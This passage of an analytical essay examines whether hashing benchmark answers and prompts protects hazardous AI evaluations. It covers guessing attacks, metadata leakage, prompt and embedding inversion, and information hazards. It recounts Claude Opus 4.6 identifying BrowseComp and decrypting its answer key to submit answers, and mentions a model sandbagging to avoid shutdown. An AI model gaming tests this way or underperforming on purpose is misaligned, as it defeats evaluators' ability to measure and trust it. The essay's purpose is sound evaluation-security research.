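An evaluator can also publish the questions and hash only the answers. Anyone can then ask a model the questions, hash its replies and count the matches without seeing the correct answers. Bricman, who proposed this in December 2023, called such a test a hashmark. He saw it as an alternative to compulsory private testing, which he feared would slow development and erode trust.

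Hashing works only for answers that a grader can check by exact match, and those tend to be short. Short answers are usually much easier to guess than whole prompts, and language models have become very good at guessing them.

### How experts build a hashmark

The protocol involves several experts and an auditor, who collects the experts' work but is not supposed to learn the answers:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, then hashes every answer with a slow hash such as Argon2, using the question as the salt. The auditor receives the questions in plain text and the answers as hashes.
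2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer what they can, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers.

Suppose four food chemists take part, and one of them asks, "Which compound gives vanilla most of its flavour?" The auditor sees only the codes in the last column, which are invented and shortened here:

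| Expert | Answer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the question | vanillin | `7c1e` |
| Second expert | vanillin | `7c1e` |
| Third expert | 4-hydroxy-3-methoxybenzaldehyde | `e05b` |
| Fourth expert | (blank) | `93d2` |

The auditor can recognise the blank by hashing an empty answer with the question. The third expert is also right, because the long name is the systematic name for vanillin, but the auditor can't tell this from the code and drops the question. If the author had added "Give the common name in lower-case letters", the three codes would probably have matched. A developer could then put the published question to a model, convert its reply to lower case, remove full stops, and hash the result to see if it matches.

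The experts don't have to show the auditor their answers, but the auditor can still try to guess them. Comparing the hashes works only if equal answers have equal hashes, so the experts can't each add a private random salt. They could share one salt that the auditor doesn't know, but they would eventually have to publish it so that the public could grade models. Matching hashes also don't prove that an answer is true, since experts who share a misconception will produce the same hash.

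### Unambiguous answers are easier to list

Bricman's advice to choose answers that are both obscure and unambiguous is hard to follow, because what makes an answer unambiguous often makes it easier to guess.

An answer has to be unambiguous because any difference in wording changes the hash. Suppose each expert who knows the answer has an 80% chance of writing it in the usual form. Five experts would all do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so the auditor would lose most of the good questions. Models would also lose marks for writing correct answers in an unexpected form.

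Hashing hides an answer only if the answer is hard to guess, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether the hashes match. Even with Bricman's Argon2 setting, which takes about a minute per hash, trying every option takes about two minutes for a yes/no question and four for a four-option question. A thousand four-option questions would take at most 67 hours on one core, or about two hours on 32 cores.

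The easiest way to get an unambiguous answer is to ask for a name from a standard list, but an attacker can try every name on the same list. If the answer is a chemical element, there are only 118 possibilities. If it is one of 10,000 common chemicals, a single processor core can try them all in a week.

Bricman also suggests asking for a chemical's SMILES code, which describes a molecule's structure in a line of text. A SMILES code for vanillin is `COc1cc(C=O)ccc1O`. An attacker would need no more guesses to find this than to find "vanillin", even though it looks much harder to guess, because software can convert a list of 10,000 chemicals into 10,000 codes. The answer is also still somewhat ambiguous, because `O=Cc1ccc(O)c(OC)c1` describes the same molecule. The experts and the developers would have to use the same software to choose between the two codes.

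An evaluator could accept several forms of an answer by publishing a hash of each, but then an attacker would need to guess only one of them. Alternatively, the grader could hash several versions of the model's reply, which would take a minute per version.

Hashing several answers together makes guessing harder without making any one answer ambiguous. Forty four-option questions have 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible answer sheets. But the grader learns only whether the whole sheet is right, and a model that gets 90% of such questions right has a 1.5% chance of getting all forty. An attacker could also start with that model's answers and change a few at a time. Only 7.7 million sheets differ from the model's in four places or fewer, and the correct one is among them 63% of the time. Searching them all would take about 15 core-years with the slow hash and less than a millisecond with SHA-256 on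 a graphics card.

Bricman considers a related design that hides some of the questions, partly because visible questions may draw attention to a dangerous subject. The evaluator encrypts the second batch of questions with a key computed from the answers to the first, so only someone who can answer the first batch can read the second. But the first batch stays public, and one misspelt answer would stop a capable model from going further. If each of ten stages depended on one answer, a model that was right 90% of the time would finish all ten only 35% of the time.

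### Guessing answers with a language model

An attacker can get the answer even from a model that rarely gets the question right. If the model has a 1% chance of producing the exact answer on each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. The attacker doesn't need to hash repeated answers again, so there are usually fewer hashes than attempts.

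Bricman foresaw this attack and argued that a hashmark only has to make the search hard enough that attackers prefer other ways of finding the information. He also argued that if a model produces the right answer within a hundred attempts, it already contained some of the knowledge. He suggested measuring knowledge by how efficiently a system narrows down the possible answers. By this measure, an expert would have a lot of knowledge, and a program that tries every string of letters would have almost none.

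The second reply is only partly convincing, because an attacker with a hundred candidate answers from a model may not know which is right, and could use a published hash to pick out any correct answer that matched it exactly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a check helps. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, answer school competition problems in mathematics up to 10,000 times each. At least one of the first 100 attempts was right for 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of the 10,000 for 98.44%. But when the researchers used majority votes or a second model to pick an answer, the best improvement between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

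Mathematics problems probably overstate the danger for factual questions, because a model can often work out a mathematical answer it has never seen. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Inside-Out*, using three small models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, a single answer was right 21.2% of the time. With 1,000 further attempts and a perfect checker, this rose to 44.3%, and every attempt at the remaining questions was wrong.

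Exact matching would have lowered the attacker's success further. The attempts included the dataset's exact wording of the answer for only about 36% of questions. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer was "Volvo Buses", but the model, Gemma 2 9B, never produced that name in 1,000 attempts. It strongly favoured "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. It sometimes answered "Volvo", which the researchers counted as correct, but the hash of "Volvo" would not have matched the hash of "Volvo Buses".

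An attacker who already has a list of manufacturers can use the model to rank them instead of waiting for it to write the right name. When Gekhman and colleagues asked the same model whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave a probability of 98%, and it gave "BMW Group" the same. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Anyone can train such a classifier on a model whose weights are public. Sorting a dictionary with a model may therefore reveal answers that repeated questioning would miss.

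Larger models know many more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without extra reasoning, the models could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25–33% of the facts. When allowed to reason first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order in the article.

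These results suggest that an attacker with a recent model could find many answers that looked obscure in 2023, either on the first try or after rewording the question a few times. They are weaker evidence about specialist knowledge that is not on Wikipedia, since developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia. A model may also refuse to answer a hazardous question, so an attacker might have to use a weaker model without such safeguards.

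Models can now look up obscure facts as well as remember them. BrowseComp, a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, has 1,266 questions about hard-to-find information. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a team of agents running that model answered 86.57% of them. So an answer on the public web no longer counts as obscure, even if a person would need days to find it. A hashmark may use questions that the best model of the year can't answer in a thousand attempts, but its hashes will still be public when better models arrive.

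Bricman hoped that later protocols might reveal how many answers are right but not which ones. He pointed out that this wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total went up or down. A grader would also have to limit the number of attempts, and nobody can enforce such a limit when everyone has a copy of the hashes.

### What a hashmark score is worth

A hashmark lets a developer test a model in private, so outsiders have to trust the developer's report. A developer can claim a perfect score to impress customers or a poor one to avoid regulation. Bricman concluded that the method is useful only to people who really want to know what their own models can do.

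The developer could back up a high score by showing the answers to one of the experts. A low score would reassure the public, but it is much harder to establish because the developer could get one by using an unhelpful prompt or testing a weaker model.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, can solve part of this problem. Bricman thought that developers might one day use them to prove that a particular model had produced a particular score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a system that does this, and suggests extending it to private benchmarks that the public knows only by a hash. It adds that a score on an unknown test is meaningless without further evidence about the test. A hashmark avoids that difficulty because its questions are public. *P⁴Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang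 and colleagues, applies zero-knowledge proofs to mathematical benchmarks, so that the public need not rely on one organiser to run the test and report the scores. Such a proof could show that the developer used the stated model and questions, but not that the prompt drew out the model's best performance.

A model's answers may also understate its knowledge. Bricman worried that a future model might answer badly on purpose to avoid being shut down or altered, and acknowledged that his protocol cannot prevent this. He thought that changing a model's internal activity might help with ordinary untruthfulness, but would be less effective against a model that had planned its deception.

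Models can score below what they know without intending to deceive. Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge by how often a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, and found on average 40% more of it in models' internal activity than in their outputs. Exact matching lowers scores further. Even without deception, a hashmark score is therefore better read as a minimum, so it is more useful for showing that a model has dangerous knowledge than for showing that it doesn't.

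Another worry was that someone might use a hashmark to train a model in a dangerous subject. Bricman replied that each answer is either right or wrong, so the model gets no credit for coming close, and that the slow hash makes every attempt take a lot of computation. The first point is now somewhat weaker, because developers routinely train models on problems with only right-or-wrong feedback. This works as long as the model sometimes succeeds, and repeated attempts make success more likely. Even so, a few hundred questions would make a poor training set, because once the attacker had found the answers, the model could memorise them without getting better at anything else.

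### Why benchmarks usually encrypt answers instead

Hashmarks seem to have had little influence on practice. Straumli AI, the company where Bricman developed the idea, said that it was using the method, but by December 2026 no major public benchmark on hazardous subjects appears to have adopted it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey that Bricman co-wrote, lists hashmarks as an idea for others to develop. Other researchers have instead tried to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the model's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), for example, describes doing this by running tests on protected hardware.

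Benchmarks more often encrypt their answers than hash them. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer architecture, stores its reference answers in encrypted files, and the testing software decrypts them only in memory. A language model then acts as judge, comparing each reply with the reference answer. This kind of judge can accept "4-hydroxy-3-methoxybenzaldehyde" for "vanillin", which a hash cannot do, but it needs the answer in readable form. QuArch's developers therefore restrict access and require users to run the judge on their own computers or through a service that guarantees not to train on the data. They also keep some questions private.

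Unlike hashing, encryption is reversible for anyone who has the key. One of the simplest methods is XOR, the bit-flipping step that HMAC also uses. Here it flips the bits of the text wherever the key has a 1:

| | Bits | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 01100101 | e |
| Key | 00110110 | 6 |
| Result | 01010011 | S |

Combining the result with the same key turns the S back into an e.

Some benchmark developers publish the key along with the encrypted file. This makes sense if they only want to keep the answers out of training data that companies collect automatically from the web. A crawler that collects billions of pages is unlikely to look up the key for one file, but a person could do so in minutes. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, recommends encrypting the file and publishing the key as one way to stop crawlers that are not deliberately looking for the answers.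 It also cites a warning against using ordinary compression instead, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp

BrowseComp encrypted its answers by XOR with a key derived from a published string, and the decryption code was public. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark during testing and decrypted its answers.

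One agent in the test divided up the work but had no tools, while the others could search the web, open pages and run code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* summarises Anthropic's account. In one case, the model began with an ordinary search that covered dozens of websites in twelve languages and used about 30 million tokens. After hundreds of failed searches, it considered whether the question was oddly specific because it came from a test. It compared the question with 122 from GAIA, another benchmark for AI agents, and ruled GAIA out. It then found BrowseComp, along with the encryption method and the key.

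Claude wrote a program to decrypt the answers, but its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file. It found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It then confirmed the one it needed with a web search before submitting it. In a second case, it submitted the decrypted answer without checking.

In sixteen other runs, the model tried the same approach and failed because of obstacles such as unreadable file formats and pages that required a login. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not regard this as an alignment failure, since nobody had told the model to limit its search. But the company was concerned about how far a model might go to complete a task, and urged researchers to treat protecting tests as a continuing contest with the models.

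Only two answers came from decryption. A better check for cheating flagged eleven in all from the team of agents, and the other nine came from benchmark material that had leaked elsewhere on the web. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the eleven questions again, and the model still got eight right. The check also flagged three more answers from a single agent, which the company marked as wrong without running them again:

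| Setup | Original score | Answers flagged | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of agents | 86.81% | 11 | 86.57% |
| Single agent | 83.97% | 3 | 83.73% |

Each correction removed three right answers out of 1,266, so the scores changed little. But a single successful decryption exposed every answer, which would matter more than the scores in a test about hazardous subjects. The other runs failed for reasons that had little to do with the encryption. Encrypting answers with a published key therefore doesn't protect them from an agent that looks for the key, though requiring a login may help.

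Claude decrypted BrowseComp's answers with a key that the benchmark's developers had published. A hash has no key, so the case isn't evidence that Claude, or any other model, can reverse one. If BrowseComp had published slow, salted hashes of its answers instead, Claude could not have decrypted them.

A model that can see the hashes could still use them to check its guesses. If it can run code, it could hash candidate answers until one matched, then submit only that one. Its score would then partly measure how many guesses it had time to test. A slow hash would reduce that number but not prevent the search. Evaluators who use a hashmark should therefore keep the hashes away from the model during the test, for example by cutting off its web access.

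## What do the data published beside a hash give away?

A long private salt stops outsiders from testing guesses against a hash, but it does not protect the other data published with the hash. Evaluators often publish an item's category, length and scores, and sometimes the models' full responses. A reader can learn a lot about the hidden prompt from these.

### Labels, lengths and scores

Suppose an attacker has a list of a million cooking questions, and one of them is a hidden test item. Three published fields could shorten the list to a few hundred:

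| Published field | Share of remaining questions that fit | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Category: bread | 10% | 100,000 |
| Task: correcting a mistake | 15% | 15,000 |
| Length: 62 characters | 2% | 300 |

A field that fits a fraction *f* of the remaining candidates removes log₂(1/*f*) bits of uncertainty. Together, these fields remove 11.7 of the original 20 bits. If the salt leaked, the attacker could test all 300 remaining candidates almost instantly. Without the salt, the attacker can't use the hash to identify the right one, but already knows from the fields that the evaluator is asking about failed loaves.

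A free-text description can reveal more than any label. For example, the description "Asks why a sourdough loaf collapses in the oven" gives away the whole question except its wording. An attacker needs the exact wording to match a hash, but the description is enough for someone who only wants to know the subject.

Length removes the most candidates in this example. If most of the questions have between 30 and 130 characters, giving the length only to within a 50-character range would leave about half of them, instead of the 2% left by the exact length. File sizes and token counts also reveal length. Because models divide text into tokens differently, the counts for three models narrow the list further than the count for one.

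An average score reveals little about an item's wording, because thousands of questions might have a solve rate of 40%. A refusal rate is more useful to someone looking for dangerous material. If models rarely refuse an item labeled hazardous, that person knows which prompt is most worth reconstructing.

Separate results for each model are even more revealing, because an attacker can test every candidate on the same models and compare the results. Suppose the right question reproduces each published result 90% of the time, and a wrong one does so 60% of the time. With 20 models, the right question would match about 18 results and a typical wrong one about 12. Only about one of the 299 wrong candidates would match 18 or more. Some benchmarks have results for many more systems. Stanford AIMS Lab cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with results for 134 systems. With that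 many, the right question would match about 121 results and a typical wrong one about 80, so the attacker would hardly ever confuse them. The attacker doesn't need the salt for this test, but does need access to the same models.

### Joining releases

If an item keeps the same identifier, readers can combine everything that anyone has published about it. Here are two invented releases about one item:

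| Release | What it gives for item 47 | Candidates left out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | Topic: sourdough starter. Answer type: number | 2,000 |
| Later dataset | Reference answer: 25 °C | 5,000 |
| Both together | All of the above | About 10 |

The first release could describe a question about hours, grams or degrees. The second could describe one about butter, yoghurt or wine. Together, they suggest that the evaluator asked how warm to keep a sourdough starter. (The last figure assumes that the fields are independent.)

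A random identifier allows this just as easily as a hash does. Under a shared salt, equal texts also have equal hashes, so readers may be able to join two releases that the publisher meant to keep apart. Using new identifiers for each release prevents the simplest kind of joining, but it also prevents honest readers from following an item over time. It may not be enough, because if both releases give results for the same 134 systems, a reader can match the rows by their patterns of scores.

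Each prompt in *BioDisclose* has a readable code that links it to the models' outputs, the automatic grades and the human annotations. The code also contains the prompt's category and type of framing, so removing the category column from a table that includes the code would not hide the category. The benchmark has 20 prompts for each of its 24 scenarios, so a reader who works out the subject of one prompt also knows the subject of the other 19 in that scenario.

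Joining files is likely to become easier as researchers publish more data about each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such releases should be the default, because average scores hide badly chosen questions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format for evaluation results, with optional space for each item's output. In October 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* held 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks. These projects help researchers find faulty questions, but a shared format also saves an attacker the work of matching up different files.

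### A database that withholds questions but shows responses

The entry for Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* in Stanford's database shows how a release can withhold a question and still give it away. The benchmark tests jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request so that a model will answer it. As of June 2026, the entry covered 48 items and six models. It stores only an identifier for each question, because the original benchmark restricts access to the text.

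For each sample item, however, the page shows the attacks' success rate and detailed records for several models. Each record contains the reworded request, the model's response and another model's explanation of its verdict. Some rewordings only add a few stray words or symbols to the original request, and the explanations often name the request's subject. According to the dataset's description, the requests come from a set of 50 in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A reader could therefore match many of the hidden questions to that list by eye.

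The harm from this leak is limited because the original requests were already public. But if an evaluator used the same layout for unpublished prompts, readers could recover much of their content, even if hashes with a perfect private salt replaced the identifiers.

*BioDisclose* plans to release responses more selectively, withholding complete responses that contain a usable procedure, redacting partly detailed ones, and generally sharing refusals and general discussion after routine screening. This sorts responses by how much dangerous detail they contain rather than how much they reveal about the prompt, and a harmless refusal can still repeat the request. The screening therefore also has to look for restated prompts, including paraphrases that a search like Bahuguna's would miss.

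### Reconstructing prompts from responses

A response contains clues to its prompt even if it never repeats the prompt's wording. A reply that explains how to rescue a collapsed loaf probably follows a question about one. Researchers have automated this kind of inference, which they call language model inversion. They usually collect many prompts and a model's responses, then train a second model to produce the prompt from the response.

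A prompt's meaning is much easier to recover from a model's responses than its exact wording, judging by the results in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They trained their method on 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections of instructions and tested it on 500 others, using one response per test prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat. It recovered 10.4% of the prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for an earlier method, and GPT-4o scored the match between the recovered and original prompts at 74.5 out of 100. For system prompts, which are longer, the method used eight responses each and recovered only 0.4% exactly, but GPT-4o scored the match at 94.2.

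*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write backwards. The researchers had the target model generate text starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result. After further training on 400 real prompts with their responses, the new model could start from the end of a response and continue backwards into the prompt. On 100 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a very small model, its exact-match score was 64.8 out of 100. That score probably includes partial credit, because the token-overlap score was slightly lower, which would be impossible if 64.8% of the prompts had matched completely. The exact-match score fell to 17 for Llama 2 7B. For GPT-4o, the method mostly recovered the meaning.

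Some evaluators also save the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens, and these contain much more information than the text. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used probabilities from up to 64 steps of a response. The table compares the shares of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that their method and an earlier text-only method recovered exactly:

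| Test prompts | From the response text | From next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, similar to the training data | 21% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | 1% | 13% |

Their method needs thousands of probabilities at each step (about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, by their estimate), so it wouldn't work on a file that lists only the five most likely tokens. It also did worse on a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered 33% of the general instructions.

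Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, conclude that no existing method can reliably recover the input from a model's output text or its raw token scores alone. Their own search method, which uses those scores and full access to the model, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens without false matches. None of these experiments used hidden items from a hazardous evaluation, and such items may be longer and less like the training data.

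Different prompts can also produce the same response, which limits what any method can recover. "What is 1 + 1?" and "What is 3 − 1?" can both produce "2", so nobody can tell from that response which question the evaluator asked. A stock refusal is similarly uninformative. The long, specific responses to hazardous prompts reveal the most, and evaluators already have good reason to withhold those.

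A published response gives attackers another way to test guesses. If the evaluator set the model to always choose the most likely token, an attacker with the same model can run a guessed prompt and compare the output with the published response. The response then works like an unsalted hash, though each guess takes much longer to test. It protects the prompt less well than a hash in one respect, because a nearly correct prompt often produces a similar response, which lets the attacker improve the guess step by step. Commercial models are harder to use for this because their providers change them, and their responses can vary even at this setting.

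### Reconstructing text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so researchers use them to search datasets and group related questions. An evaluator might publish the embeddings of hidden prompts so that readers can see how varied the prompts are.

According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), early attacks recovered only an unordered collection of words. In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which recovers whole sentences in three steps:

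1. A trained model writes a first guess from the embedding.
2. The attacker computes the guess's own embedding.
3. A second trained model compares the two embeddings and corrects the guess. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

In its strongest test, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Such gradual correction doesn't work on SHA-256 hashes.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to newer commercial services. They tested 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, with up to five corrections. A match could differ in capital letters and surrounding spaces:

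| Kind of text | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related figure may be high because many of those questions begin with the same phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often their models would have guessed correctly without the embeddings. They also tried only one method with limited searching, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Training the models for OpenAI's service took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, and an attacker could then reuse them on any text.

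Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no collection of leaked texts with their embeddings. It has a language model write candidate sentences and checks them by querying the embedding service. All the attacks in that survey require either such a collection or access to the embedding model, but anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding service. An evaluator who wants to show that the prompts are varied could publish the number of groups they fall into and keep the embeddings private.

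### How to check a release

Before publishing, the evaluator should list every field in the files that readers will download. The paper's description isn't enough, because prompts can remain inside longer records, as they did in the h4rm3l entry. The list should also include file names, logs and anything already published about the same items.

| Field | What a reader could infer | Less revealing version |
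|---|---|---|
| Category or description | The subject, or even the whole question | A broader category |
| Length, file size or token count | Which candidates are the right length | A wide range |
| Score or refusal for each model | Which candidates produce the same pattern | Totals for groups of items |
| Reference answer | What the question asks for | No answer |
| Response or judge's explanation | The meaning, and sometimes the wording | The verdict alone |
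| Token probabilities or embedding | Much of the wording | Neither |
| Identifier | Which records elsewhere describe the same item | A new random identifier for each release |

The evaluator then needs to join all the tables, as an attacker would, and give every item's combined record to someone who has never seen the prompts. That person should try to write the hidden question, perhaps with help from a privately run language model. If any attempt has the same meaning as the original, the record reveals too much, even if the attempt would not match the hash.

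Removing fields makes the data less useful to honest readers. With only totals for groups of 20 items, they can still compare models but can't find a faulty question that distorted a score. The evaluator could give the full records to vetted reviewers and publish only the totals. Before each later release, the evaluator has to check again what the data reveal, since a new column may be harmless alone but revealing when combined with one that readers saved years ago.

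## If someone can guess the text, does confirming it add danger?

An attacker can match a hash only by first producing the text behind it, so a defender of hashing could argue that the attacker learns nothing new from a match. Bricman makes this argument for hashed answers, writing that developers can uncover the answers only if they already have them.

Confirming a guess adds no danger if the attacker already had the text and knew how useful it was, but it does add danger if the text was one of many guesses and only the hash match singled it out.

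### Matching a prompt that is already public

The defence works best when an evaluator has copied a whole prompt from a public source. For example, anyone can read the harmful requests in HarmBench, so an attacker who matches one of them gains no new wording. If the evaluator's paper says the test includes all of HarmBench, the attacker learns nothing from the match.

The match can still hurt the evaluator, because a developer who learns which public questions are in a hidden test could train a model on them. That would spoil the scores without making anyone more dangerous.

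Developers of the file-storage system Tahoe-LAFS once relied on the same defence, but Drew Perttula and Brian Warner showed in March 2008 that it failed. Tahoe-LAFS encrypted each file with a key derived from the file, so outsiders with a copy could check whether a user was storing it. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2008), in *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption*, recalls that he had planned to reassure users that outsiders might recognise publicly known files but could learn nothing about personal ones. However, a form letter from a bank is mostly standard text, so an attacker who has received the same letter can try possible account numbers until one version matches.

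This attacker also produces the full text before matching it, as the defence requires, but produces it among many wrong versions and can identify the real account number only from the match.

### Completing a redacted example

Evaluators sometimes publish most of a hidden item on purpose. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to show at least one example item with an answer, but allow them to black out the dangerous parts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends one example question in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, with hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus.

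Redacting an example question is a sensible compromise by itself. But if the evaluator also publishes a hash of the complete question with a public salt, an attacker could recover a short redacted passage by testing guesses against the hash, as with any partly known text. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the example's salt private or publishing no hash for it.

### Choosing among 1,000 candidates

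An attacker can also start without knowing any of the hidden text. Suppose some pastry chefs have agreed on the best way to bake a new cheesecake, and an evaluator publishes the question with a public salt and a SHA-256 hash of the answer. A beginner has the recipe but doesn't know the oven temperature or the baking time. With 25 plausible temperatures (100 to 220 °C in steps of five) and 40 plausible times (5 to 200 minutes in steps of five), there are 1,000 combinations. The beginner hashes them all in well under a second and finds that "130 °C, 85 minutes" matches.

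If each cheesecake came out only right or wrong, the beginner would have to bake about 500 on average to find the answer. A real cook would need far fewer, because they would notice whether a cake was burnt or runny, but with the hash the beginner can find the answer without baking any. With Bricman's slow hash, the search would take longer, about 17 hours on one processor core, but the beginner would learn just as much.

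As with published fields such as length, a match gives the attacker log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability they had given that candidate of being right. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, this is about ten bits, all of which come from the chefs' judgement. If a language model had already given the right combination a probability of 1/20, the match would provide 4.3 bits, compared with only one bit at a probability of 1/2. So the "they already knew it" argument becomes more accurate as the attacker's judgement improves.

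Language models often produce a right answer without being able to pick it out, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments with repeated attempts at mathematics problems. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap as the share of questions for which at least one of a model's attempts is right, minus the share for which the attempt selected as best is right. A perfect verifier, one that always recognises a right answer, would reduce the gap to zero. The paper reports that with such a verifier the small model Llama 3.1 8B can match a model almost nine times its size on two sets of mathematics problems.

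A public hash is close to a perfect verifier for one question. It practically never accepts a wrong answer, though it rejects right answers that are worded differently. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that verifiers that are accurate, easy to run and hard to fool exist today only in formal domains such as proofs, running programs and games. In the paper's simulation, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality chose from 4,096 candidates and achieved 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have. An evaluator who publishes hashes of answers in a subject with no good verifier therefore gives attackers one they could not easily build.

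Attackers can partly check guesses without a hash. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many imperfect verifiers to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, which raised its average score on reasoning and mathematics tests to 87.7%, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes experiments with invented facts in which models were better at checking a fact than at producing it, but only after enough exposure to it. A hash would help attackers most with facts that a model can mention but cannot reliably recognise as true.

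### Hazardous questions and hazardous answers

The danger depends on what the bits are about, not how many there are. Ten bits about cheesecake are harmless. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes three relevant kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially effective idea or piece of data, even if it is already known.

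Many prompts in misuse tests ask for dangerous content without containing any. Others describe a procedure in detail and ask for help with one step. These harmless equivalents show how much more an attacker could gain from some texts than from others:

| Hidden text | Harmless equivalent | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A bare request | "How do I stop a soufflé collapsing?" | Perhaps an idea, but no method |
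| A request with technical detail | "I fold in the egg whites in three batches and bake at 190 °C, but the centre sinks. What should I change?" | Most of a method and its weak point |
| A reference answer | "Bake at 180 °C and keep the door shut for 20 minutes." | The solution, with experts' approval |

Recovering a bare request could matter more if a model would answer it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that models should refuse from ordinary users. The most permissive model gave substantive answers to 379 of them, though the study did not check their accuracy. But an attacker who can guess a bare request can put it to that model without consulting a hash, and would learn from a match only that experts thought the request worth testing.

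Evaluators already guard answers more closely than questions. SecureBio, which developed BioTIER, shares some of its private test tasks with AI companies but withholds the solutions and other scoring information. For *BioDisclose*, the scoring information includes five critical details per scenario that human graders look for in a model's response. A list of those details could be more useful to an attacker than all 20 of the scenario's prompts.

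### What the experts' selection reveals

Bostrom warns against assuming that further discussion of a public idea is harmless. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to consider, and learning which ones worry experts shortens the search.

A match can reveal that specialists find a question worrying, even if the question itself is public. Suppose an evaluator picks the 25 questions that specialists find most worrying from a general list of ten million. An attacker who matches all 25 has narrowed ten million questions to 25, which is 18.6 bits of information about each. If the 25 came from HarmBench, the match would reveal much less, because everything in that collection is already labelled harmful.

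BioTIER's selection of prompts would be especially informative. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. Models should refuse 398 of them, and SecureBio uses those 398 as a guide to what it must leave out of its own public reports. If SecureBio published hashes of them with a public salt, anyone who matched a guess to a hash would learn that biosecurity specialists consider the topic too hazardous to print.

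The other 144 prompts are benign, so a match with an unlabelled list of all 542 hashes would be less informative. If every prompt were equally easy to guess, a matched prompt would have a 46% chance of being among the 249 highest-risk prompts. The true chance would probably be lower, because the benign prompts are generally shorter and easier to guess. If each hash had a risk label, the attacker would know for certain whether the matched prompt was in the highest-risk group.

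Marshall and colleagues reported that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one high-risk theme, but they similarly replaced the theme's name with a code. The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators should normally publish their main findings, but that a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish.

### Does hiding a text attract attackers?

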